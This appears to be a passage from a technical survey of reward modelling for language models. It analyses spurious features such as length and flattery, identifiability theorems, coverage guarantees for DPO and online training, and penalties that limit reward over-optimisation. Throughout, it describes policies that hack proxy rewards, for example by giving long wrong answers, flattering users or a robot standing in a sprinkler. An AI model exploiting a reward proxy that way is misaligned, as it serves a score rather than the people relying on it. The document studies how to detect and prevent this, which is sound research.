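| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial design helps as long as some training examples are mismatched, even if only a tenth are. When none are, it does slightly worse than the base model, although it still scores higher on matched examples (68.4% versus 64.1%). Changing the architecture made better use of overlap but did not remove the need for it. The experiment also had easier conditions than practice, where developers rarely know what objective a user had in mind.

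To help identify which features influenced a choice, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that annotators give a short reason for it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) presents a training method that uses such reasons. In its experiments, ordinary methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, which the paper attributes to the extra samples reinforcing reliance on spurious features. The method that used reasons kept improving, and it still worked when 75% of the comparisons had no reason attached. However, reasons can only reveal influences that annotators notice, and someone who picks an answer because it flattered them is unlikely to write that down.

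### Recovering what is independent of length

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about when a developer can recover the non-spurious features of a text without a list of them. One theorem requires a measured proxy for the spurious features, written S, such as word count or the presence of a stock phrase.

The theorem assumes that an invertible function g produces each text T from hidden features Z, so that T = g(Z) and the text determines every hidden feature. This can hold only approximately for language, because the proof treats hidden features as continuous, and there are too few distinct texts to match every possible value. The features may influence one another. Those statistically independent of S form the group Z_C, and the rest form Z_S.

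Ng and colleagues also assume that S produces enough variation. For any event that does not depend on Z_C alone, such as "the answer has more padding than average", the probability must differ between at least two values of S. They conclude that a model of the same form that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S will recover Z_C, up to an invertible transformation. The recovered features then contain all the information in Z_C and none from Z_S. Preference labels are used only afterwards, to train a reward model on the recovered features.

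The proof works by contradiction. The learned features are independent of S, so the chance that they fall in a given region is the same at every value of S. If they depended on Z_S, some region would correspond to an event involving Z_S, and by assumption the probability of that event would change with S. The proof also uses overlap, meaning that every combination of hidden features is possible at every value of S, although the theorem does not list this condition. If S is length, for example, even a ten-word answer must have some chance of containing a complete explanation.

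### How much variation is enough

In some simple cases S needs more than two values, although Ng and colleagues state that two are enough. Suppose S records whether an answer is long or short, and quality q is independent of length. Let padding p be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in long answers and −1 in short ones. Then p² has the same distribution in both groups, so the mixture q + p² is independent of S, just as q is. Anyone who knows the mixture and p can work out q, so a model with the hidden features q + p² and p reproduces the data as well as one with q and p. A reward model trained on the mixture would respond to padding.

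This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumption fails here. Whether p lies between −1 and 1 depends on padding, but it is equally likely to do so in long and short answers. A third group of answers with an average padding of zero would reveal the mixture, since p² would be smaller on average in that group.

Other mixtures remain possible however many values there are. Suppose accuracy and clarity are independent standard normal variables, both unrelated to padding. Each answer is a point on a plot, with accuracy on one axis and clarity on the other, and we rotate that point around the origin by an angle equal to the answer's padding. The points are distributed the same way in every direction from the origin, so rotation does not change their distribution, and the rotated features are independent of padding and of any stand-in for it. They fit the data perfectly. But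 adding enough padding to rotate the point by 180 degrees would make an accurate, clear answer look inaccurate and unclear. The assumption about variation fails here too, as it does whenever the features in Z_C vary continuously and independently of those in Z_S.

Training may still find the plain features, which are simpler than the rotated ones, but the theorem does not guarantee this here. In a simulation where S had two values, the learned features and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83 (1 is perfect). Ng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to imperfect optimisation and limited data. Leftover mixing would also lower R².

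### Independent features are not always the causal ones

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem recovers the features that are independent of S, and these need not be the ones that make an answer good. If S is length and complete answers tend to be longer, completeness belongs to Z_S. Suppose the true reward is accuracy plus completeness, two independent features with equal variance, and only accuracy is independent of length. A reward model trained on Z_C can use accuracy alone, so it ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Conversely, flattery stays in Z_C if it is unrelated to length, and the reward model will learn to reward it if the annotators did.

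Ng and colleagues describe the recovered features as counterfactually invariant. This follows from their causal graph only because S and quality have no common cause in it.

Their method, CARD, uses a network that compresses each text into hidden features and reconstructs the text from them. A penalty discourages dependence between S and the features meant to represent Z_C. All their experiments concern the theorem that uses a stand-in.

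To test for sycophancy, they used questions in which the user suggests a right or wrong answer. They inserted "Yes, you are right" into 80% of the preferred answers when the user was right, and into 20% of the rejected answers when the user was wrong. They then varied these rates in the test data. At the worst rate, CARD was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for a reward model with the MMD penalty described earlier and 47% for an ordinary reward model. CARD's accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of that of a model trained without the inserted phrase.

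The theorem does not explain this success. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 80% of the answers with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness is therefore statistically dependent on the phrase, so with the phrase as the stand-in, the theorem puts correctness in Z_S, among the features to discard.

The other text experiment used shoe reviews, which the reward model had to match with the word "positive" or "negative". In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Worst-case accuracy was 60% for CARD, 34% with the MMD penalty and 31% for an ordinary reward model, while random scores got 49%. The paper describes no exceptions to the pairing of sentiment with topic in the training data. If there were none, the data lacked overlap between the two, and labels alone could not have separated them.

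A reward model trained on all of CARD's hidden features, including the spurious ones, reached a worst-case accuracy of 55%. This suggests that most of the improvement over 31% came from replacing the ordinary text representation. Dropping the spurious features added another 5 points and had a larger effect on a direct measure of topic bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

### What all annotators have in common

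The other theorem by Ng and colleagues needs no stand-in and relies on differences between annotators. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden features, plus noise. In the paper's example, one annotator uses features 1 to 4 and another uses features 3 to 5, so they share features 3 and 4. The theorem states that the shared features can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, under four assumptions:

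- The distribution of rewards determines its own parameters, as it does for normally distributed noise.
- The texts vary in every hidden feature, with no feature a fixed combination of the others.
- The annotators' weights vary just as fully, so there must be at least as many annotators as features.
- Among annotators who use the same features, no fixed combination of the weights cancels out, except with probability zero.

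The proof first shows that any model that fits the rewards perfectly has the right features, though possibly mixed linearly. It then selects a fit in which each annotator uses as few features as possible. Mixing an unshared feature into a shared one would give some annotators extra features, so the sparse fit keeps the shared group separate. The fitting problem caps the number of features in each annotator's learned weights and in the shared group at their true values, which a developer would not know.

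The theorem also assumes that the developer sees a numerical reward from each annotator, but preference data contain only choices between answers, usually one choice per pair.

Ng and colleagues add two conditions to get from shared features to causal ones. Every annotator must use every causal feature, and no spurious feature may influence all annotators. They point out that both conditions are necessary, because the method can't distinguish a bias that everyone has from a shared value. If all annotators respond to flattery, the method will classify flattery as causal.

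Adding annotators makes one of the two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. Suppose each annotator independently has a 95% chance of being swayed by flattery and a 2% chance of never checking accuracy. With 10 annotators, there is a 60% chance that flattery sways them all and an 82% chance that they all use accuracy. With 100 annotators, the first chance falls to 0.6%, but the second falls to 13%, because a single careless annotator can remove a causal feature from the shared group. A practical version would have to look for features that most annotators use, rather than all, and the theorem does not cover that case.

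### Data from several sources

Differences between datasets can also help tell causal features from spurious ones. Suppose that in one dataset all right answers are long and all wrong ones short, while in another all right answers are short and all wrong ones long. Neither dataset alone can separate correctness from length, but together they contain all four combinations of the two.

Yang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for CausalRM, their method for splitting an answer's features into causal and non-causal lists. They assume that the data come from several environments that differ only in how the spurious features arise. They also assume that the reward depends on the causal features in the same way in every environment and, given those features, is independent of the spurious ones. Under these assumptions, the data determine the causal features up to an invertible transformation.

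So some data could force the right features into CausalRM's causal list. However, its loss function has no term that compares environments, so it doesn't enforce the stability that the theorem relies on. And a bias that annotators have in every environment would still count as causal.

### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Developers can also create the missing combinations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* does this with a method called CROME. A language model reads a question with its preferred and rejected answers and names five attributes that should determine quality. It then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute, or the preferred answer to worsen one, with instructions to keep everything else the same. CROME pairs each rewrite with its original, giving a new preference pair whose winner is known in advance.

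CROME also adds ties by taking two answers to one question, attaching them to an unrelated question and labeling them equally good, since neither answers it. This should teach the reward model not to favor an answer for its style alone. The developers generate about ten times as many rewritten pairs as there were original ones, then keep those that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

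A reward model can satisfy these ties and still reward length. Take the score relevance × (quality + 0.2 × length), where relevance is 0 for an answer to the wrong question and 1 otherwise. Both answers to an unrelated question score 0, so every tie holds exactly, but longer answers to the right question still get extra points. The paper nearly acknowledges this in saying that the ties train a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant.

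The quality of the data also depends on the language model that names the attributes. For a request to tabulate two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, though many other researchers count format as a spurious feature. The abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026 reflects this dependence, describing the attributes as ones that are causally relevant "or the oracle deems to be".

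The rewrites also change more than the intended attribute. To make the preferred table less clear, the language model deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about clearing forests. These deletions also made the answer less complete, but an automatic check passed the rewrite as having changed only clarity. Reber and colleagues found the same problem in their double rewrites. Switching an attribute and then switching it back did not restore the original distribution of scores.

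### What exact rewrites would reveal

CROME's theorem, in the June 2025 version of the paper, assumes that the rewrites are exact. Each answer has k causal attributes C₁, …, C_k and ℓ spurious ones S₁, …, S_ℓ, all equal to +1 or −1. The true reward is quadratic in the causal attributes:

true reward = Σ θᵢCᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼCᵢCⱼ.

The learned reward may also include spurious attributes, products of spurious attributes, and products of a causal and a spurious attribute. Each rewrite flips one randomly chosen causal attribute and leaves everything else unchanged. This is possible only if no causal attribute affects a spurious one. Length fails this condition if making an answer more complete makes it longer, and the paper notes that rewriting a causal attribute can also change spurious ones.

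Under these assumptions, rewriting is a powerful source of data. Flipping Cᵢ changes the learned reward by

−2Cᵢ × (weight on Cᵢ + Σ weightᵢⱼ × Cⱼ + Σ weightᵢₛ × Sₛ),

where the sums cover the other attributes that interact with Cᵢ. If the developer knows how much each rewrite changes the true reward, every rewrite gives one linear equation in these weights. With 5 causal attributes and 100 spurious ones, there are 5 + 10 + 500 = 515 weights that involve a causal attribute. Ordinary algebra can therefore find them all from 515 rewrites, as long as the answers are varied enough to make the equations independent. That is a form of overlap, since an attribute that every answer has cannot be told apart from a constant.

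Weights on spurious attributes alone do not appear in the equations, because the rewrites never change those attributes. Among all the rewards that fit, the theorem selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. A weight on length alone, for example, would add to the sum without improving the fit, so it becomes zero. CROME's loss does not penalize this sum, and its training data include the original comparisons, in which spurious attributes vary. In practice, CROME has to rely on the ties to remove these weights, and the theorem leaves the ties out. The theorem also assumes that the differences in true reward are known, while CROME trains on labels that give only the winner.

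### The constants in CROME's theorem

The theorem aims to show that the number of rewrites needed grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. Let m be the number of rewrites, and let N be a group of the largest coefficients in the true reward, with fewer than k/80 members. With high probability, according to the proof, the distance between the learned and true coefficients is at most

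4√2 × (sum of the absolute coefficients outside N) × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m)).

If all the nonzero coefficients fit into N, the sum is zero and recovery is exact. CROME's prompt asks for five attributes, and 5/80 is about 0.06, so N must be empty. The guarantee of exact recovery then applies only to a true reward with no nonzero coefficients, which gives every answer the same value.

Naming more attributes does not help. Every attribute that affects the reward must appear in at least one nonzero coefficient, and each coefficient involves at most two attributes. A reward that depends on all k attributes therefore has at least k/2 nonzero coefficients, which is 40 times the limit. So the exact-recovery case can never apply to a reward that depends on all the causal attributes.

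The general bound is vacuous for five attributes. Even with unlimited rewrites, it allows an error of 4.5 times the sum of the absolute values of the true coefficients, but the error can never exceed twice that sum. This is because the learned coefficients have the smallest possible sum of absolute values, so their sum is at most that of the true coefficients.

With N empty, the bound falls below this trivial limit only when the number of attributes, k, is at least 12, and the proof has a gap in that range. One step requires the average squared change in each attribute to be within 4/k of 1 when rewrites are unlimited. Each rewrite flips one of the k attributes, changing it by 2, so the average squared change is 4/k. The step therefore fails for every k above 8. At k = 12, for example, the average is 0.33, which differs from 1 by 0.67, twice what the step allows.

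## Whether the data cover the answers an optimised policy will give

A reward model can be accurate on average over its training data but badly wrong about the answers an optimised policy writes, because the average gives little weight to rare answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 in the data is long and wrong, and the reward model scores all such answers 1 when their true reward is 0. If it makes no other mistakes, its mean squared error is 0.001 on the data and 0.5 on the answers of a policy that gives long wrong answers half the time.

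Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use this gap to explain why true reward rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' measurements. In their account, the policy's answers move away from the data as training proceeds. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because the data cannot show what reward a missing answer would have earned.

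### The coverage coefficient

Let π(y) be the probability that a policy gives the answer y, and μ(y) the share of answers in the data that are y. The coverage coefficient of the policy is the average ratio of the two, over answers drawn from the policy:

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/μ(y)] = Σ π(y)²/μ(y).

C(π) equals 1 if the policy matches the data distribution, and it is infinite if the policy can give an answer that could never appear in the data. With many prompts, C(π) also averages over the prompts. When the base policy produced the data, C(π) is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the base policy.

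In the example, suppose the policy gives long wrong answers half the time and otherwise keeps the proportions in the data. Then

C(π) = 0.5 × (0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.999) ≈ 250.

Almost all of this comes from the long wrong answers.

### From error on the data to error under the policy

Let e(y) be the score of an answer minus its true reward. The average size of the error under the policy is

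Σ π(y)|e(y)| = Σ [π(y)/√μ(y)] × [√μ(y) |e(y)|].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. Therefore

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × mean squared error on the data).

If the mean squared error on the data is 0.01, the limit for this policy is √(250 × 0.01), or about 1.6. When rewards and scores both run from 0 to 1, no error can exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. To lower the limit to 0.1, the developer would need a mean squared error of 0.00004.

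The limit is loose, but the average error can still be large. A reward model with scores between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error of 0.01 can have an average error of 0.55 under this policy if it overrates every long wrong answer by 1 and spreads the rest of its error evenly. If scores have no maximum, the model can overrate those answers by 3.2, which raises the average error to the limit of 1.6.

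Preference data do not fix the level of the scores on each prompt, so the inequality needs a small adjustment. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base policy's average on each prompt from both the score and the true reward before measuring the error. Huang and colleagues compare the policy's answer with one from the base policy and measure the error in the difference between their scores. The same coefficient applies, because the second answer comes from the base policy both in training and in use.

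### One good policy or every policy

Suppose a developer chooses the policy π̂ with the highest average score and wants to know how far its true reward falls below that of some good policy π*. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π*, the shortfall is at most

(how much the scores underrate π*) + (how much the scores overrate π̂).

The first term depends on C(π*), the coefficient of one fixed policy. The second is harder to bound, because training may have picked π̂ because the reward model scores its answers too highly. Xiong and colleagues say this difficulty arises because the errors and the chosen policy depend on the same data. Without a further safeguard, the bound has to use the largest coefficient of any policy that training could choose. Such a guarantee requires all-policy coverage rather than single-policy coverage, which concerns only π*.

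The gap between the two can be large. Suppose the data contain 50% short right answers, 49.9% short wrong ones and 0.1% long wrong ones, with a mean squared error of 0.01. Each policy in the table keeps the data's proportions within each kind of answer.

| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the data | 1 | 0.10 |
| Always short and right | 2 | 0.14 |
| Long and wrong half the time | 250 | 1.6 |
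| Always long and wrong | 1,000 | 3.2 |

For a developer who wants to match an always-correct policy, all-policy coverage gives a limit of 0.14 + 3.2, which guarantees nothing. A method that needs only single-policy coverage can guarantee a limit that is a small multiple of 0.14.

The data must cover a good policy to some extent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues, which measures coverage by the largest ratio instead of the average one. If that ratio is finite for the optimal policy, enough data will bring a learner as close to the optimum as desired. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data. Nobody can compute the ratio exactly from the data because it depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points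 out.

All-policy coverage is unachievable for language models. If the base policy gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in an ordinary 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A policy that always gives that answer therefore has a coefficient of about 10³⁰, even if the answer is excellent. Only policies that spread their probability over many answers have small coefficients. For example, restricting the base policy to its correct answers gives a coefficient of 2 if the base policy is right half the time on every prompt.

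### DPO and online training

DPO generates no new answers during training, while online reinforcement learning trains the policy on answers it has just generated. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the two methods need different coverage. They also measure coverage by the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base model, and they judge a policy by its true reward minus a KL penalty.

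Song and colleagues' counterexample for DPO has three possible answers, of which the base policy gives only the first two. Suppose those two are equally likely and equally good. The DPO loss depends only on how the new policy divides its probability between them, so a policy that gives each 5% and the third answer 90% has the same loss as the base policy. They also prove that DPO can fail even if its implicit score for each of the first two answers is nearly right, as well as the difference between the scores. A policy that gives the first two answers 45% each and the third 10% comes close to meeting that condition.

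By their measure this failure is infinitely bad, but the infinity comes from the KL penalty. The true reward is bounded, so the loss of it is too, and a real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. The result still shows that DPO restrains the policy only on answers in the data.

Online training measures the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so it notices when probability moves to the third one. If scores lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the base policy. Song and colleagues therefore need coverage only for policies within that distance. They prove that the shortfall is at most of order

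K × √(mean squared error on the data),

where K is the largest ratio that any such policy reaches.

K can still be very large. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 can give 10% of its probability to an answer that the base policy gives once in about 570,000 tries, a ratio of 57,000. If R′ and the largest true reward are both 1, the shortfall cannot exceed 4, but a root mean squared error of 0.1 then yields a limit of at least 5,700, ignoring constants. Such a limit rules out no possible shortfall, although Song and colleagues call their bound "never vacuous" because K is always finite. They acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially, and they assume that K is reasonably small.

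They also tested the idea by adding to DPO a KL penalty on the policy's own answers. With a summarising model of 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The improvement was in the direction expected from the theory. However, the coverage coefficient relative to the base policy is always at least e^KL, and e^49 is more than 10²¹, so even the better model was far outside the range where the error-transfer inequality gives a useful limit.

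### Charging for poor coverage

Huang and colleagues obtain a guarantee under single-policy coverage by penalising chi-squared divergence, which charges the policy for its coverage coefficient. A simplified version of their argument shows why this works. Let m be the mean squared error on the data, and let training maximise

average score − β × C(π).

The scores overrate the chosen policy by at most √(C(π̂) × m), and the penalty charges it β × C(π̂). The first quantity minus the second never exceeds m/(4β), however large C(π̂) is. The shortfall is therefore at most

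√(C(π*) × m) + β × C(π*) + m/(4β),

which no longer contains the coefficient of the chosen policy. A KL penalty cannot do the same job, because KL divergence may grow only as the logarithm of the coefficient while the possible error grows as its square root.

With the best choice of β, the limit is 2√(C(π*) × m). For the policy in the table that is always right, C(π*) is 2. If m is 0.01, the best β is about 0.035 and the limit is 0.28, so the trained policy must be right at least 72% of the time. This guarantee is non-trivial, but it assumes that the developer already has a mean squared error of 0.01. The version in the first section accounts for the number of labelled pairs needed to reach such an error.

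χPO, the method Huang and colleagues propose, builds the penalty into DPO. Where the DPO loss uses the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the base policy's, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm. They illustrate the difference with four answers. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the set-up is as follows:

- A safe answer has a true reward of 0.5, and the base policy gives it half the time.
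- Two rare answers each have a base probability of 1 in 2,000. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0.
- A common answer with a true reward of 0 takes up the remaining probability.

There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The labels then give no information about which of the two is good, and the reward model may rank the worthless one higher. If it does, DPO with β = 0.032 gives the worthless rare answer more than 99.9% of the time. At the same β, χPO gives it less than 1% of the time and the safe answer about 99% of the time.

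A stronger KL penalty would fix DPO's failure in this case. At β = 0.145, DPO gives the safe answer 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every β.

The best β for their method depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, and they say it is unclear how to choose β from data. If the coverage is unknown, the limit they prove grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

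The guarantee requires that the base policy produced the data, but Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) observe in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that developers often break this condition. For example, the answers in UltraFeedback came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose probabilities other developers cannot obtain. Barla and colleagues train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and use the lowest adjusted probability that any policy assigns to an answer, which favours answers on which the policies agree. They prove a guarantee under single-policy coverage without knowing which models wrote the answers, but it holds only when the method learns about each prompt and answer separately. A language model shares what it learns across answers, so the theorem does not cover the models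 in their experiments.

Developers can also improve coverage by collecting new comparisons as training proceeds. In Xiong and colleagues' scheme, one answer in each new pair comes from the current best policy. If the existing data are thin, the other comes from a policy chosen to differ from the best one in ways the data cover poorly. The second policy matters because a policy can stop covering good answers while it improves. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a single-prompt problem in which ordinary policy-gradient training starts with good coverage, then passes through a stage where coverage is exponentially worse even though the average reward rises throughout.

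### Full coverage with a policy that cannot fit the rewards

Guarantees for DPO usually assume that the set of candidate policies is rich enough. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this assumption, that for any bounded reward the set contains the best policy under a KL penalty. They then bound DPO's shortfall using the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the set. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show how DPO can go wrong when the set is not rich enough, even with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

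Their example has three answers, with true rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middling) and 0 (worst). The base policy gives each a third of the time, so no policy can raise any answer's probability more than threefold. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

e^(−θ) for the best answer, e^θ for the middling one and 1 for the worst.

Raising the middling answer therefore always lowers the best one relative to the worst. If almost all the comparisons are between the middling answer and the worst, DPO correctly learns that the middling answer is better and raises θ. The table shows the results at β = 1.

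| Policy | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs middling against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' positive result, which assumes that DPO's implicit scores are accurate on the base policy's answers. Here, no value of θ makes those scores accurate.

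The example depends on a lopsided choice of pairs. If the base policy had generated both answers in each pair independently, the three comparisons would be equally common, and DPO would improve on the base policy, as the last row shows. The base policy's coverage doesn't help in the example because the data hardly contain the best answer. Even with the lopsided pairs, a policy with enough parameters would recover all three rewards from unlimited data, as long as every comparison appeared sometimes.

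A separate reward model avoids the problem if it can represent the rewards. Training then looks for the best available θ, and since θ = 0 gives the base policy, the average reward cannot fall below that policy's. Gopalan and colleagues approximate this within DPO by giving each answer in the data an extra adjustable number, so training can fit the labels without pushing θ the wrong way. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with this method correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 27.1% when trained with standard DPO.

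### Covered features and missing answers

The coverage coefficient treats answers as unrelated to each other, but a reward model that uses features can learn about one answer from another, as the previous section explained.

For linear rewards and scores, the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives a limit in terms of features. Let x be the difference in features between two answers, and let S be the second-moment matrix of such differences in the data. Then

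squared error on x ≤ (xᵀS⁻¹x) × mean squared error on the data's pairs.

Xiong and colleagues use a closely related quantity to measure how uncertain a reward model is about a comparison. This quantity does not depend on the probability of either answer.

Suppose the differences in quality and length between answers each have a second moment of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. If one answer is better and longer than another by one unit each, the factor xᵀS⁻¹x is about 1. If it is one unit longer but one unit worse, the factor is 200. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the limit on the error is about 0.1 for the first comparison and 1.4 for the second. A policy that exploits length will produce the second kind of comparison, and its limit is so large because quality and length rarely vary separately in the data. If the correlation were exactly 1, the error on that comparison would have no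 limit. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) draws the same conclusion about choosing which examples to label: if the data lack a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no choice of labels can recover it.

Conversely, a reward model can correctly evaluate an answer that never appears in the data. In an example from Song and colleagues, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and only the first two appear in the data. If the true weights are 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the first answer the best and undermine the example.) A policy that always gives the third answer has an infinite coverage coefficient. Yet the model can learn from the labels that the second answer is worth 4.5 more than the first, and because the reward is linear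 in the features, the third must be worth another 4.5.

Song and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features. The labels covered only 50 of the answers, but both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best answer, which was unlabelled. In a second simulation the answers shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of the unseen answers although it had no information about whether they were good.

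The extrapolation depends on the assumption that reward is linear. Suppose the three answers have 100, 400 and 700 words, and readers value the extra detail up to 400 words but find 700 tedious, so the longest answer's true reward is 2. The linear model fits the labels on the two shorter answers perfectly but still gives the longest answer a score of 10.

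## Assumptions about how far the policy is optimised

A developer who cannot remove a reward model's faults can still limit how far a policy exploits them. The guarantees for this approach allow for errors in the score but rely on assumptions about their size or shape. They apply to policies that stay close to the base policy or avoid unfamiliar answers.

### A bound from correlation and distance

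Laidlaw and colleagues, who require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, also prove a lower bound on a policy's true reward. To derive it, rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the base policy's answers. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = r × true reward + rest,

where r is the correlation. Over the base policy's answers, the rest averages 0, has variance 1 − r² and does not correlate with the true reward.

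Under a new policy, the rest can have a positive average and so raise the proxy without raising the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. Subtracting this worst case from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations.

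If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. The policy with the highest lower bound maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

The theorem holds for every policy that gives only answers the base policy could give. It therefore covers any policy that training reaches, as well as the exact optimum.

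The invented reward model from the first section, which overrates a long wrong answer and has an r of 0.87, illustrates the bound. The exact optimum of the penalised objective is right 88% of the time, and the bound guarantees at least 76%. The better of the two KL penalties in that section gives 78%. For a policy that always gives the long wrong answer, the bound is below 0%, so it rules nothing out.

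### Good policies that the bound misses

Laidlaw and colleagues show that a weaker proxy does not guarantee a larger gain, despite the factor 1/r. The proxy gain is never more than √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. This factor is 0.5 at r = 0.8 and 0.21 at r = 0.4.

For any r between 0 and 1, they also construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. At r = 0.5, this amounts to a base policy that chooses at random between a good answer (true reward 1, proxy 1) and a bad one (true reward −1, proxy 0) on two thirds of prompts. The other prompts have only one possible answer (true reward 0, proxy −1). Always choosing the good answer raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the bound allows a fall of 0.60 standard deviations.

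The bound is so pessimistic here because much of the proxy's variation comes from differences between prompts, which no policy can change. Subtracting each reward's average under the base policy for each prompt removes that variation. The correlation in the example then rises to 1, and the bound guarantees the full gain. This adjustment suits language models because their learned reward scores have no fixed baseline for each prompt.

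### The correlation that nobody observes

Computing r requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned reward has r ≥ 1 − ε if its mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, but computing that error also requires the true reward. A developer with preference labels can estimate the reward model's agreement with the annotators, but this overstates r if the annotators prefer longer responses and the reward model also scores them higher.

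Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, computing the correlation on that sample, and using the lower end of a confidence interval. This can fail when the reward model's worst errors are rare. In the invented example, where 5% of the base policy's answers are long and wrong, a sample of 50 has an 8% chance of containing none of them. The estimated correlation is then exactly 1, the standard formula for the interval breaks down, and the penalty λ is zero, which leaves the policy unrestrained.

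### Small changes that accumulate

The bound concerns how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a language model that answers single prompts, comparing these frequencies is the same as comparing the probabilities of its answers. In longer tasks, the usual penalty compares the two policies' choices at each step, which can miss large differences in the states those choices lead to.

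Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of slipping from a good state into a bad one, from which it never returns, and each later step counts for 1% less than the one before. Doubling the chance of slipping to 2% cuts the discounted time in the good state by a third. Yet the KL divergence between the two policies' choices in that state is only 0.004. If the proxy favours the bad state, a KL penalty this small won't stop the policy from moving there.

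Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of step-by-step penalties including KL and chi-squared, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised objective but has less true reward than the base policy. They expect the distinction to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), penalises differences between the two policies' visits. It trains a second network to tell the visits apart and uses that network's output to estimate the ratio between them. Besides the traffic and pandemic simulations, they tested an insulin controller whose proxy counts the cost of insulin instead of the patient's health, and a tomato-watering robot that can stand in a sprinkler where every tomato appears watered. The language-model test used a reward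 model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
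| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy scored well below the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on visits recovered 86% of the available improvement in the insulin task but only 11% in the pandemic task. With enough optimisation, a policy could also hack the 8-billion-parameter reward model, so nobody trained a language model on it.

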